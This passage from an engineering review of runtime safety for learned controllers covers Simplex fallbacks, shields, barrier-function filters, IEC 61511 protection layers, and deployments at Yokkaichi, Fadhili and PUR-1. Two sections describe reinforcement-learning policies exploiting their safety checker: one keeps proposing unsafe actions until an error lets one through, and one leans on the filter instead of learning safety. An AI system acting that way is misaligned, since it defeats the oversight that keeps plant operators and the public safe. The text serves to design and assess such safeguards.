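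In the invented data hall, the fallback could be full cooling, which lowers the air temperature by 0.8 °C per step, or by 0.3 °C during a surge. Every temperature up to 27 °C is therefore recoverable. Suppose a poor policy always proposes a cooling effort of 0.10, which lets the air warm by 0.37 °C per step. Near the limit, the decision module rejects the proposal and the fallback cools the air for one step. The policy then takes over and the air soon warms back to the limit, so the fallback runs about once every 16 minutes.

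Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering", and it wears out equipment. If full cooling meant starting an extra chiller, the chiller would start almost four times an hour, but the Trane trials allowed only one start or stop every two hours. The usual remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the plant meets a separate release condition. If the fallback runs until the air is below 25 °C, it starts only about every 50 minutes.

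Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback controller in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. They added rules for returning control to the neural controller, and retrained the neural controller after it had proposed an unsafe action.

The F-16 fighter has had a system of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot as the advanced controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts where a fixed recovery manoeuvre (roll level, then pull up) would take the aircraft, and performs the manoeuvre if that path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

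The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. Plant operators can also switch off an over-cautious checker.

### Shields

Some safety rules concern sequences of actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, and compute a checker called a shield from them. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. One of the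 rules is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big),$$

where $G$ means "at every step" and each $X$ moves one second ahead. If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds.

A program turns the rules and a rough model of the tank into a game with 602 positions. The environment determines how the water level changes, the shield sets the valve position, and the shield loses if any rule is broken. The program finds every position from which the environment could force a loss, and the shield blocks all actions that might lead to such a position. In the example, it stops the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow add 6 litres, which could fill the tank from 94.

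Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more actions than the rules and the model require. The proof depends on the model, and the game counts any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the shield. If a worn valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could overflow the tank even if the shield worked as designed.

### Control barrier function filters

A control barrier function filter changes the command gradually instead of switching to a fallback. Its margin $h$, like the certificates that verifiers check offline, is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Of the actions that keep the margin from shrinking too fast, the filter selects the one closest to the proposed action at each step. *Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2026) applies such a filter to simulated buildings, with the distance from the comfort limits as the margin.

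In the data hall, the margin is $h = 27 - T$. Suppose the filter requires the next margin to be at least 80% of the current one. Since $T_{t+1} = T_t + 0.5 - 1.3\,u_t$, the condition is

$$h_t - 0.5 + 1.3\,u_t \ge 0.8\,h_t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u_t \ge \frac{0.5 - 0.2\,h_t}{1.3}.$$

At 26 °C the margin is 1, so the minimum permitted effort is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. The filter would raise a policy output of 0.10 to 0.23 but leave an output of 0.40 unchanged.

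If the real temperature may rise by up to $w$ more per step than the model predicts, the filter adds $w$ to the 0.5. The last column below shows the temperature at which the air would settle if the policy always proposed no cooling and the model were exact.

| Allowance for model error, $w$ (°C per step) | Least effort at 26 °C | Air settles at (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 27.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 26.25 |
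| 0.5 (covers the surge) | 0.62 | 24.5 |

Without an allowance, a steady error of 0.15 °C per step would let the same policy warm the hall to 27.75 °C. But an allowance large enough for the surge keeps the air 1 °C cooler than normal operation requires, and the owner pays for the extra cooling all year.

Much of that caution comes from the 80% rule. If the filter required only that the next margin not be negative, the air could settle at 26.5 °C with the same allowance. But the filter would then do nothing until the air was close to the limit, and would intervene abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues describe this trade-off as common in designing such filters.

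Now suppose a fault cuts the cooling term from $1.3u$ to $0.4u$. If the filter knows about the fault, its condition (with no allowance) becomes $0.4\,u \ge 0.5 - 0.2\,h$. At 26.5 °C only full effort satisfies this, and above 26.5 °C no permitted action exists. The filter has failed, and protection must act. Full cooling wouldn't help for long, because the air would still warm by 0.1 °C per step and reach 27 °C in 25 minutes. The hall needs the separate fallback equipment that can shut servers down. (The Trane controller also handed control back when its filter left no permitted action, but the old controller would be using the same broken cooler.)

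A filter that doesn't account for the fault is more dangerous because it keeps finding permitted actions. At 26.5 °C it requires an effort of 0.31 and predicts a rise of 0.1 °C, but the air warms by 0.38 °C. Even at 27 °C it requires an effort of only 0.385. Comparing each prediction with the next reading would expose the problem. The 0.28 °C difference at 26.5 °C is well above an allowance of 0.15 °C, so an engineer could use that allowance as an alarm threshold.

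### Predictive filters

The barrier filter checks only one step ahead. Suppose the operators schedule a computing job that will heat the hall by 1.6 °C per step for six steps (half an hour). Full cooling removes only 1.3 °C per step, so the air will warm by 1.8 °C during the job and must be at or below 25.2 °C when it starts. A one-step filter could let the air reach 26.5 °C just before the job, and even full cooling could not then keep it within the limit.

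A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead. In outline, it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2$$

subject to every predicted state staying within the limits and the last one lying in a known safe region. It applies only $u_0$ and keeps the rest as a backup plan. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) introduced a version for nonlinear plants that uses a statistical model of how the plant responds. The calculation resembles model predictive control, except that it tries to stay close to the policy's command instead of optimising performance.

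The backup plan depends on the model, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor model errors can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation that penalises breaking a limit instead of forbidding it. This problem always has a solution, which steers the plant back towards states where the original filter works. They demonstrate the method only on numerical examples.

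Correcting early can also reduce the total correction needed. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trains a model to estimate how much correction will be needed later, and the filter can use this estimate to intervene before the current command becomes unsafe. In a collision-avoidance task with 100 starting conditions not used in training, this roughly halved the total correction.

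Some filters of these kinds have run on real vehicles. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), a robot in a hallway full of obstacles received a constant command to accelerate forwards at 2 m/s². The filter, running 20 times a second, steered it around the obstacles and stopped it in front of the last one. In a second experiment, a human operator deliberately drove the robot at tree trunks in a forest, and the filter prevented the collisions. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a driver tried to race a car round an oval track. The filter slowed the car before the turns and kept it within the road edges, even when the driver misjudged a turn.

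In these experiments the commands came from people or a fixed rule, and the filters were the learned part. The tests show that such filters can keep up with real sensors and motors, but a short run without a collision gives little evidence about rare failures. A learned filter also needs its own proof or tests, since the safety argument depends on it.

### Changing the policy without a new safety argument

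The main attraction of runtime assurance is that the safety argument rests on the checker rather than the learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the checker doesn't become harder to verify as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers needn't verify it again when the policy changes. For a controller that retrains every day, verifying the checker once could replace a daily safety review.

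Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft from September 2026 with theory but no experiments, work out when this is true. They assume the worst possible policy, one that knows the plant's true state, sees what the checker will permit and tries to cause harm. They then require three things:

- The whole set of actions that the checker permits must be safe. Testing each proposed action separately is not enough.
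- The policy must have no other route to the equipment.
- The fallback must have its own safety argument, which holds whatever the policy does.

The first condition rules out a common kind of checker. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the policy keeps proposing different actions until one passes. If all the proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is

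$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. The Trane controller screened about 100,000 candidates at each step with learned predictions. Its errors for similar candidates were surely not independent, so this formula doesn't apply directly. But choosing the cheapest survivor probably favours candidates whose temperatures the networks underestimate. The barrier filter in the data hall avoids the problem, because it computes one range of permitted efforts and further proposals don't change it.

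A policy can also bypass the checker without separate wiring. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check when the policy reports high confidence. In a plant, a maintenance mode that sends commands straight to the valves would have the same effect.

If the three conditions hold, the chance of a violation during a run satisfies

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

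Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the plant's true state is ever outside the set of states the checker considers possible, $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the checker makes a mistake at step $t$, given that set, and $\eta$ is the chance that the design-time argument for the plant and its fallback fails. No term depends on the policy. Even an $\varepsilon_t$ of one in a million adds up to about 10% over a year of five-minute steps. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation with no random tests, which makes every $\varepsilon_t$ zero.

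The third condition is hard to meet with real hardware, because a fallback that sometimes fails on demand will fail more often if the policy triggers it more often. Retraining the policy could increase the number of demands even if the checker is unchanged. An owner can therefore retrain freely only if the fallback's safety argument covers any number of demands, or if something limits how often the policy may trigger it. The theory also assumes a single checker, while a plant may have separate ones for its fans and pumps.

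### Sensor errors and delays

The checker relies on measurements of the plant's state, which are never exact. Wan and colleagues permit only actions that are safe in every state the plant could be in, given the measurements. If the hall's sensor reads 26.0 °C and may be wrong by 0.3 °C, the checker must allow for a temperature of 26.3 °C, which raises the minimum permitted effort from 0.23 to 0.28.

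With many sensors, the errors have to be treated together. If each of 13 sensors has a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right only 51% of the time.

Better calculation can't make up for missing information. Take two states of the plant and an action that is safe in only one of them. Let $\beta$ be the chance that the checker blocks the action in the safe state, $\alpha$ the chance that it permits an unsafe action in the other, and $\delta$ a measure, from 0 to 1, of how well the measurements distinguish the two states. Wan and colleagues prove that every checker satisfies

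$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

A sensor stuck at 22 °C gives the same reading whether the hall is at 22 or 26.9 °C, so $\delta$ is zero. A checker that lets the policy switch the cooling off 99% of the time at 22 °C must also let it do so 99% of the time at 26.9 °C. A second sensor would distinguish the two cases. Without one, the checker can either permit only actions that are safe at both temperatures or hand control to a fallback that doesn't rely on the stuck sensor.

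Hobbs and colleagues describe separate monitors that check for missing signals, stale readings and values outside a reasonable range. These would catch a dead sensor, but a sensor stuck at a plausible 22 °C would pass a range check.

Delays reduce the set of recoverable states. If the hall's fallback needs ten minutes to start a spare chiller, the air can warm by 1 °C before cooling begins, or by 2 °C in a surge. The switch then has to happen by 26 °C, or by 25 °C to allow for a surge. On TCV, a plasma displacement could double in half a millisecond, so a handover that took that long would halve the largest displacement from which the fallback could recover.

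### Policies that lean on the filter

A policy that always proposed zero cooling would have learned nothing about safety, but it would never break the limit in the data hall as long as the filter worked and had an exact model. It would also save energy by keeping the air as warm as the filter allowed, so its record would look excellent.

Training with a checker, or shield, in place can encourage a policy to keep proposing unsafe actions. When the shield corrects an unsafe proposal, the training program can give the policy the reward for the corrected action, so the policy has no reason to avoid proposing the unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalising unsafe proposals, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will stop making them. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

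In simulated buildings, Wang recorded the predicted temperature violation before and after safety layers corrected the controller's actions. For a rule-based controller, the layers reduced the average violation from 0.736 to 0.302. Wang then trained a small neural policy, partly built from a quantum circuit, with a limit on how much correction it could rely on. The total correction fell from 0.329 to 0.261, and the violation before correction fell from 0.048 to 0.043. The policy also used about 9% more energy, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

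Wang's results table also shows that, for every learned policy, the predicted violation was higher after correction than before, rising from 0.043 to 0.305 for the policy just described. The paper's argument about masking doesn't explain this increase. One likely cause is the second safety layer, which keeps equipment settings close to those in past logs whether or not this helps control the temperature. A checker that protects one limit can worsen violations of another, so its tests have to cover all the limits.

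Wang also ran the policies with the second layer switched off. One conventional neural policy had averaged 586 kWh per run with the layer on. Without it, the policy chose physically absurd combinations of settings, and simulated energy use rose to 2.6 million kWh. An owner could run the same test in simulation before trusting a controller's clean record.

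## Independent protection in chemical plants and fission reactors

A filter in the control software needs a plant model, working sensors and a computer that responds on time, and it usually shares some of these with the controller it checks. Chemical companies and reactor operators have therefore kept their existing protection systems when they connected learned controllers. They base most of the safety argument on that equipment. Engineers can calculate how often a pressure trip will fail and test it every year without knowing the policy's weights. The argument fails if one fault can disable both the controller and the trip, or if the controller triggers the trip too often.

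### What independence requires

HSE lists sensors, wiring, logic, actuators and utilities as parts that may need physical separation. Network connections belong on the list too, because many learned controllers run on computers far from the plant.

| Shared part | What one fault could do | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hide a high pressure from both the controller and the trip | A second sensor, preferably of another type |
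| Logic | Stop control and protection at the same moment | A separate computer or relay circuit |
| Valve | Stick open, so that the trip cannot close it | A separate shut-off valve |
| Power or compressed air | Disable emergency cooling along with the controller | Valves that close when power is lost, or a backup supply |
| Network | Let a wrong or malicious message change a trip limit | No remote write access to the protection system |

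The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard (IEC, 2003), allows control and protection systems to exchange operating information if this does not compromise safety. A learned controller may therefore read the trip's pressure sensor, but it must have no way to change the trip's settings. If ordinary control functions share the trip's hardware, everything on that hardware that could harm the safety function must meet the trip's safety integrity level (SIL). Applying this requirement to a neural network would remove the main advantage of a separate trip, which is that the controller does not have to meet the trip's SIL.

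The standard also normally requires the protection system to keep the plant in a safe state after a trip until somebody resets it, so a policy cannot restart the plant just because the pressure has fallen. Operators must also normally have a manual stop, such as a push button, that works without the computer that triggers the trip.

The 2003 edition of the standard said little about attackers. The 2016 edition added a security risk assessment covering deliberate attacks on the protection system, according to Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a long-standing member of the standard's American committee. A cloud-based controller makes that assessment harder because it needs a permanent connection to the plant's network.

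A policy and a trip that run on separate equipment can still fail together because of the same design error. If engineers train the policy in a simulator and use the same simulator to set the trip point, an underestimate of the pressure rise affects both. The trip then acts too late in the same situation that the policy handles badly.

### Layer of protection analysis

To decide how reliable the protection must be, process engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They take one accident at a time, such as a vessel that bursts after the controller closes its outlet valve, and estimate how often the first failure happens. They then multiply by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each independent layer that could stop the accident:

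$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{demand}} \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \dots$$

If the calculated accident rate is higher than the owner can tolerate, the plant needs another protection layer or a more reliable one. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently.

Under IEC 61511, an analyst may not assume that an ordinary control system, one not designed to the standard, causes dangerous demands on protection less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour. The limit is in clause 8.2.2 of the 2003 edition, and the 2016 wording that Marszal reads out keeps the same figure. That is 0.088 demands per year, which most companies round to 0.1.

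Engineers complain about this rule in almost every LOPA meeting, according to Marszal, and he agrees that the failure rate it assumes is pessimistic. If it were accurate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. He defends the rule because anyone who claims a better figure is claiming a SIL 1 controller and has to design and maintain it as one. He also argues that plants often change ordinary control loops without a formal review, or leave them in manual mode, and that hardware failure statistics do not capture this.

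Suppose the owner of the vessel can tolerate one burst in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year. The combined protection then needs a PFD of 10⁻⁵ / 0.088, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 also protects the vessel, the trip needs a PFD of only 1.1 × 10⁻². The second row gives the figures for a learned controller that causes ten times as many demands.

| Dangerous demands per year | PFD needed from the trip alone | PFD needed from the trip with a relief valve |
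|---|---|---|
| 0.088 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 1.1 × 10⁻² (SIL 1) |
| 0.88 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ (SIL 4) | 1.1 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2) |

So the controller's behaviour still matters even with independent protection. With the relief valve, a tenfold rise in demands means the owner needs a SIL 2 trip instead of a SIL 1 trip, which may require duplicate valves or more frequent tests. Without the relief valve, the owner needs SIL 4, which IEC tells process companies to avoid where they reasonably can because that reliability is hard to achieve and maintain. Under the standard, the owner should consider a safer process design or an extra layer of protection.

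The SIL band alone is too coarse for this decision. The 61508 Association's example trip reduced risk by a factor of 295, which is well within the SIL 2 band. Together with the relief valve, it would allow one burst in about 340,000 years at the lower demand rate. At the higher rate, it would allow one in about 34,000 years, three times as often as the owner can tolerate, even though the trip still meets the SIL 2 requirement in the table.

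A sensor shared by the controller and the trip can raise the accident rate as much as a bad controller can. Suppose that one demand in 100 starts with a faulty pressure transmitter that the trip also uses. The trip then fails and only the relief valve remains, which adds 0.00088 × 0.01, or 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year. That nearly doubles the accident rate, and a better trip computer would not reduce this added risk. The standard permits such shared devices only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. It also calls for checking whether the same deposits could plug a relief valve and the protection system's sensors. If they could, the owner could not multiply the PFDs of the valve and the protection system either.

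The owner may be able to count a software filter on the policy's commands as another layer of protection. If the filter runs on the ordinary control system, IEC limits its credit to a risk reduction of less than ten, unless the owner designs it to the safety standard. Kenexis adds that the current edition allows at most two such credits per accident scenario, and that a control computer with a second one on hot standby does not count as redundant. A credit of nearly ten would roughly cancel the tenfold rise in demands in the example, but the filter should get no credit for an accident in which it relies on the same sensor that misled the policy.

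### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The longest public record of a learned controller in a chemical plant comes from Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The control-system maker Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, announced that the controller had run part of the process for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). It directly set the positions of two valves to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and the product within specification, while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam.

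Conventional control had not managed this job, partly because rain and snow upset the column. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that operators had been adjusting the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, or some 35,000 times a year. The learned controller therefore replaced people rather than a PID loop, and it may well have reduced mistakes. ENEOS, which bought the business in April 2022, deliberately chose a process of this kind and left alone the loops that already worked.

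The 35 days came at the end of an 18-month project:

1. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant and trained the policy in it with FKDPP, an RL algorithm that it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.
2. Engineers compared the policy's commands with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong.
3. They ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain, or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
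4. For six months, operators typed the settings they accepted into the control system by hand.
5. The policy took direct control, within rule-based limits on its commands.

The fourth step provides evidence that shadow mode cannot, because the plant responds to the policy's own commands. It is also slower and safer than direct control. An operator who rejects an occasional bad command keeps the plant safe, but the rejection prevents anyone from learning what the policy would have done next.

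The plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active throughout. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and operators could stop it and return to conventional operation. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said at a Yokogawa conference that the AI model was "never the only safety barrier". The public accounts do not identify which sensors, valves and networks the safety systems share with the controller, so an outsider cannot check their independence against the table above.

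During the 35 days, no operator took over manually and the plant made no product outside its specification. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recounts that a few operators telephoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant's staff say that the AI keeps the level within about 5% of the target and that they would like to reach 2%.

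Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of operation, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Steam use had fallen by 40% compared with manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the level in the column. As evidence of robustness, the companies also reported that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. However, Yokogawa's later account describes a new and more stable version that began running after the shutdown of spring 2022. Both accounts may be true if the old model would have worked and the engineers improved it anyway, but in that case the year of operation mostly tested the new version.

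### What four years of operation can support

Sakura says the controller has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. If it caused no dangerous demand in four years, or about 35,000 hours, the usual 95% upper limit on the demand rate is 3/35,000, or 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 0.75 demands a year. An analyst who relied on this record alone would have to assume nearly nine times as many demands as the 10⁻⁵ rule permits for an ordinary control system. In the pressure-vessel example, that increase would raise the required trip from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

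Even that calculation is optimistic, because it ignores maintenance shutdowns, treats all versions of the model as one, and takes "no problems caused by the model" to mean that the model never pushed the column to a trip limit. The companies have not published how many trips or interlock activations occurred, or how many commands the rule-based limits changed, which are the numbers an analyst would want first. Some of them should be easy to collect, since HSE expects the protection system to indicate whenever something has required it to act.

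Marszal describes how companies take a failure rate of 0.1 a year for a PID loop from an internal standard, without examining the individual loop's design or duty. They can do this because plants have run so many similar loops for so long that the figure is known to be cautious. Learned controllers have no comparable operating record yet, and their faults are more likely to be systematic than random. The 10⁻⁵ rule only sets the lowest failure rate an analyst may assume. It provides no evidence that a new type of controller achieves that rate, and the analyst still has to record the assumed demand rate and the reasons for it.

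The kind of demand matters as well as the number. Staff at Yokkaichi point out that the policy can operate both valves at once, which a person cannot, and that it sometimes makes moves no human would think of. This helps save steam, but a hazard analysis written for manual operation may have considered each valve at its worst position separately, and a trip sized for one wrong valve may be too slow for two. Before the handover, somebody should check both valves at every combination of extreme positions the policy's limits allow, including those the policy seems unlikely to choose.

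### From one column to a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several RL agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Acid gas removal uses a liquid amine to strip carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. The agents use the same FKDPP algorithm as the controller at Yokkaichi, but the process is larger and more hazardous.

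Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. It then relied on the plant's existing safety functions, which the agents reach through Yokogawa's ordinary control system, CENTUM VP. In initial figures from an evaluation still under way, Yokogawa reported that the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed much less manual intervention. It did not report how often the safety functions had acted.

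When several agents control one process, their demands on the protection system add up. Suppose two agents can each push the same vessel to its limit, and each does so at exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour. Together they cause 0.18 demands a year, so the trip in the earlier example needs a PFD of 5.7 × 10⁻³, which is already SIL 2. The agents can also cause trouble together that neither would cause alone, for example if each responds to the other's corrections and the flow between them starts to oscillate. Under the IEC standard, the designers of a protection system are expected to identify process states that are safe individually but hazardous in combination. Identifying these combinations is probably the most important part of the analysis for coordinated agents.

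Yokogawa has since turned the technique into a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) gives 19 November 2026 as the first day of sale for a version of CENTUM with built-in AI functions, including support for AI control. Buyers will no longer need an 18-month joint research project to obtain a learned controller. They will still need a hazard analysis and months of supervised running, as with the first one, because a software release supplies neither.

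### Remote control of a research reactor

On 13 July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that a team from the laboratory, Purdue University and the University of Illinois had automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor, from another state. It described this as a first. The system linked high-performance computers in Idaho, a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia and the reactor in Indiana.

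The team calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor through DeepLynx, the laboratory's data and control platform. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so pulling it out raises the power and pushing it in lowers it. The team aimed only to hold the power steady and reduce small fluctuations. They started with a conventional digital control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model to make it more autonomous. Nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand during the demonstration.

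Accounts of the RL stage are vague. Idaho National Laboratory describes a model running in software that simulates the reactor's physics, while Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes a model that itself simulates the physics. Neither specifies how many of the real rod's movements the learned policy chose, or how long it was in use. They also give no figures for the power changes, the delay between the sites or the number of runs, so the policy can't be compared with the conventional loop it followed.

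The remote system worked alongside the reactor's own safety controls, which could override it at any time. Chris Ritter, who directs scientific computing and AI at the laboratory, called this "the safety case", but a full safety case would also have to show that the system could not disable those controls or give them false information.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), a technical description of the PUR-1 reactor facility and its simulator, explains that natural circulation cools the reactor's core without pumps. The reactor also runs at low power, so little heat remains to be removed after a shutdown. A trip that inserts the control rods is therefore nearly enough to make the reactor safe, which would not be true at a large power station.

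PUR-1 was the first reactor in the United States licensed to run with fully digital instrumentation and control. Engineers often make protection independent by using a different technology from the control system, such as relays beside a computer. When both the control and protection systems are digital, they have to check more carefully for shared software, networks and maintenance tools. If the remote connection to Idaho failed in the middle of a rod movement, equipment at the reactor would have to detect the failure and either stop the rod, insert it or hand over to the local controller. The public announcement does not describe that fallback.

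A reviewer would also want to know how much the auxiliary rod can change the chain reaction. If pulling it out completely at full speed raised the power only slowly and slightly, the protection system would have plenty of time to respond, and even the worst policy could do little harm. That would be stronger evidence of safety than any test of the policy, because it depends only on the rod and its motor. According to the technical description, the core has three control rods, but the announcement does not explain how the auxiliary rod relates to them.

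Further experiments may come from a project with the University of New Mexico, which Chatzidakis (2026), the associate director of PUR-1, outlined in slides from March 2026. The project aims to validate semi-autonomous control experimentally and demonstrate its use in PUR-1 and in VSLIMM, a small reactor design.

### Microreactors in simulation

Most other RL work on fission does not use a physical reactor. Much of it concerns microreactors, small reactors that developers hope to run with few or no operators on site. Many microreactor designs control the chain reaction with drums around the core. Each drum has a neutron absorber on one side, and turning that side towards the core lowers the power.

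*Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained policies to choose drum positions as the fuel burns up. The policy has to keep the reactor critical, meaning that the chain reaction just sustains itself, and keep the power balanced across the core. The detailed physics program, Serpent, is too slow for training, so the researchers trained on a fast approximation fitted to its results. A real reactor would therefore differ from the training environment wherever the approximation departs from Serpent or Serpent departs from the reactor. More runs of Serpent can reveal errors in the approximation, but finding errors in Serpent itself requires measurements on a reactor.

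A team at the University of Michigan gave each of eight drums its own agent in a simulated reactor that had to follow changes in power demand. The separate agents could keep the power symmetrical around the core while moving the drums independently, which a single agent controlling all eight had failed to learn. As the team added more noise to the power measurements, the learned controllers tracked the target more closely than PID did and moved the drums less. According to *ANS's NERS publishes report on machine learning and microreactors*, the researchers say the model needs extensive validation in more complex and realistic conditions before commercial use.

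The simulations provide numbers that are missing from PUR-1, although only PUR-1 used a real rod. Neither shows how often the controller would drive the reactor to a trip limit, which is the rate that a layer of protection analysis starts from. This rate can't be inferred from a low average tracking error, since a policy can follow the target closely for a year and still turn a drum the wrong way when a sensor fails. Simulated studies could estimate it now by adding trip limits, sensor faults and drum failures to the simulator and counting how often each controller reaches a limit. The estimate would be only as good as the assumed fault rates, but it would let a designer see whether the learned controller needs better protection than the PID controller it outperforms.

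## Monitoring, retraining and operator takeover after deployment

An estimate of how often a controller will push its plant to a trip limit holds only while the plant stays the same. Luo and colleagues report that scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and that cleaning the heat exchanger restores its efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates them. During the Trane trials, engineers also made several changes to the software that passes the controller's commands to the equipment. Control Global reports that the composition of the column's feed at Yokkaichi changes from day to day.

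### Monitors and their blind spots

The simplest monitor is a range check, which catches a broken wire or a reading in the wrong unit but not a sensor stuck at a plausible value. A check on the rate of change helps a little. In the invented data hall, the air warms by only 1.0 °C per step even in a surge with the cooling off, so a larger jump suggests a sensor fault. In the Trane trials, automatic checks caught many of the faults in live data. The team found others only by watching the controller's performance closely, or after the system had taken control away from it.

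A second type of monitor measures how far the current readings are from the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $x$ is the list of current measurements, $\mu$ their average in the training data and $\Sigma$ their covariance, which describes how they vary together. Hot weather and a low cooling effort may each be common but rarely occur together, and the distance is large when they do. It does not measure danger, though. An empty hall on a freezing night may be far from the training data and perfectly safe, while a worn valve can change the plant's response without moving any reading out of its familiar range.

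Such monitors can be simple. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only the average of each simulated run and the run's similarity to a summary of the training data. Its detector matched or beat more elaborate ones with about a six-hundredth of the computation. A cooling plant runs continuously, so its owner would have to pick a period, such as a day, and wait for it to end before checking it.

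Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble, which the Trane controller used to reject actions, can also serve as a monitor. It tends to rise when the plant enters conditions with little training data, but in both uses it misses errors that all the networks share.

Prediction error compares each new reading with a plant model's forecast. For the data hall it is

$$r_{t+1} = T_{t+1} - (T_t + 0.5 - 1.3\,u_t).$$

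If the sensor sticks at 22 °C while the cooling is off, the model predicts 22.5 °C and the error is −0.5 °C at every step, so this monitor catches a fault that passes the range check. But if the sensor always reads 2 °C too low, the offset cancels out and the error is zero. Finding an offset takes a second sensor. Luo and colleagues plotted readings from each chiller's own temperature sensor against readings from the one on the common supply pipe, using times when only that chiller was running. The two readings should nearly agree at those times, and the plots showed where they differed.

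A model that updates itself can hide a fault. The DCVerse platform of Zhang and colleagues keeps its digital twin accurate as equipment ages by repeatedly choosing the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \|y_i - \hat y(x_i,\theta)\|^2,$$

the squared difference between measurements and predictions. If the hall's cooler slowly lost capacity, such a twin would lower its cooling coefficient from 1.3 to, say, 1.1, and the prediction error would stay small. The owner should therefore set limits on the parameters too, or keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

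The last type of monitor counts events, such as commands that the runtime filter changed, hand-backs to the fallback controller, and near misses (in the hall, perhaps any reading above 26 °C). These counts relate directly to safety, but they accumulate slowly. If the filter normally intervenes four times a month, ten or more interventions in a month would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so a count that high would justify an investigation. A low count is harder to interpret, because the policy may have improved, somebody may have relaxed a limit (as happened in the Trane trials), or the filter may be using the same faulty sensor as the policy.

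### False alarms and detection delay

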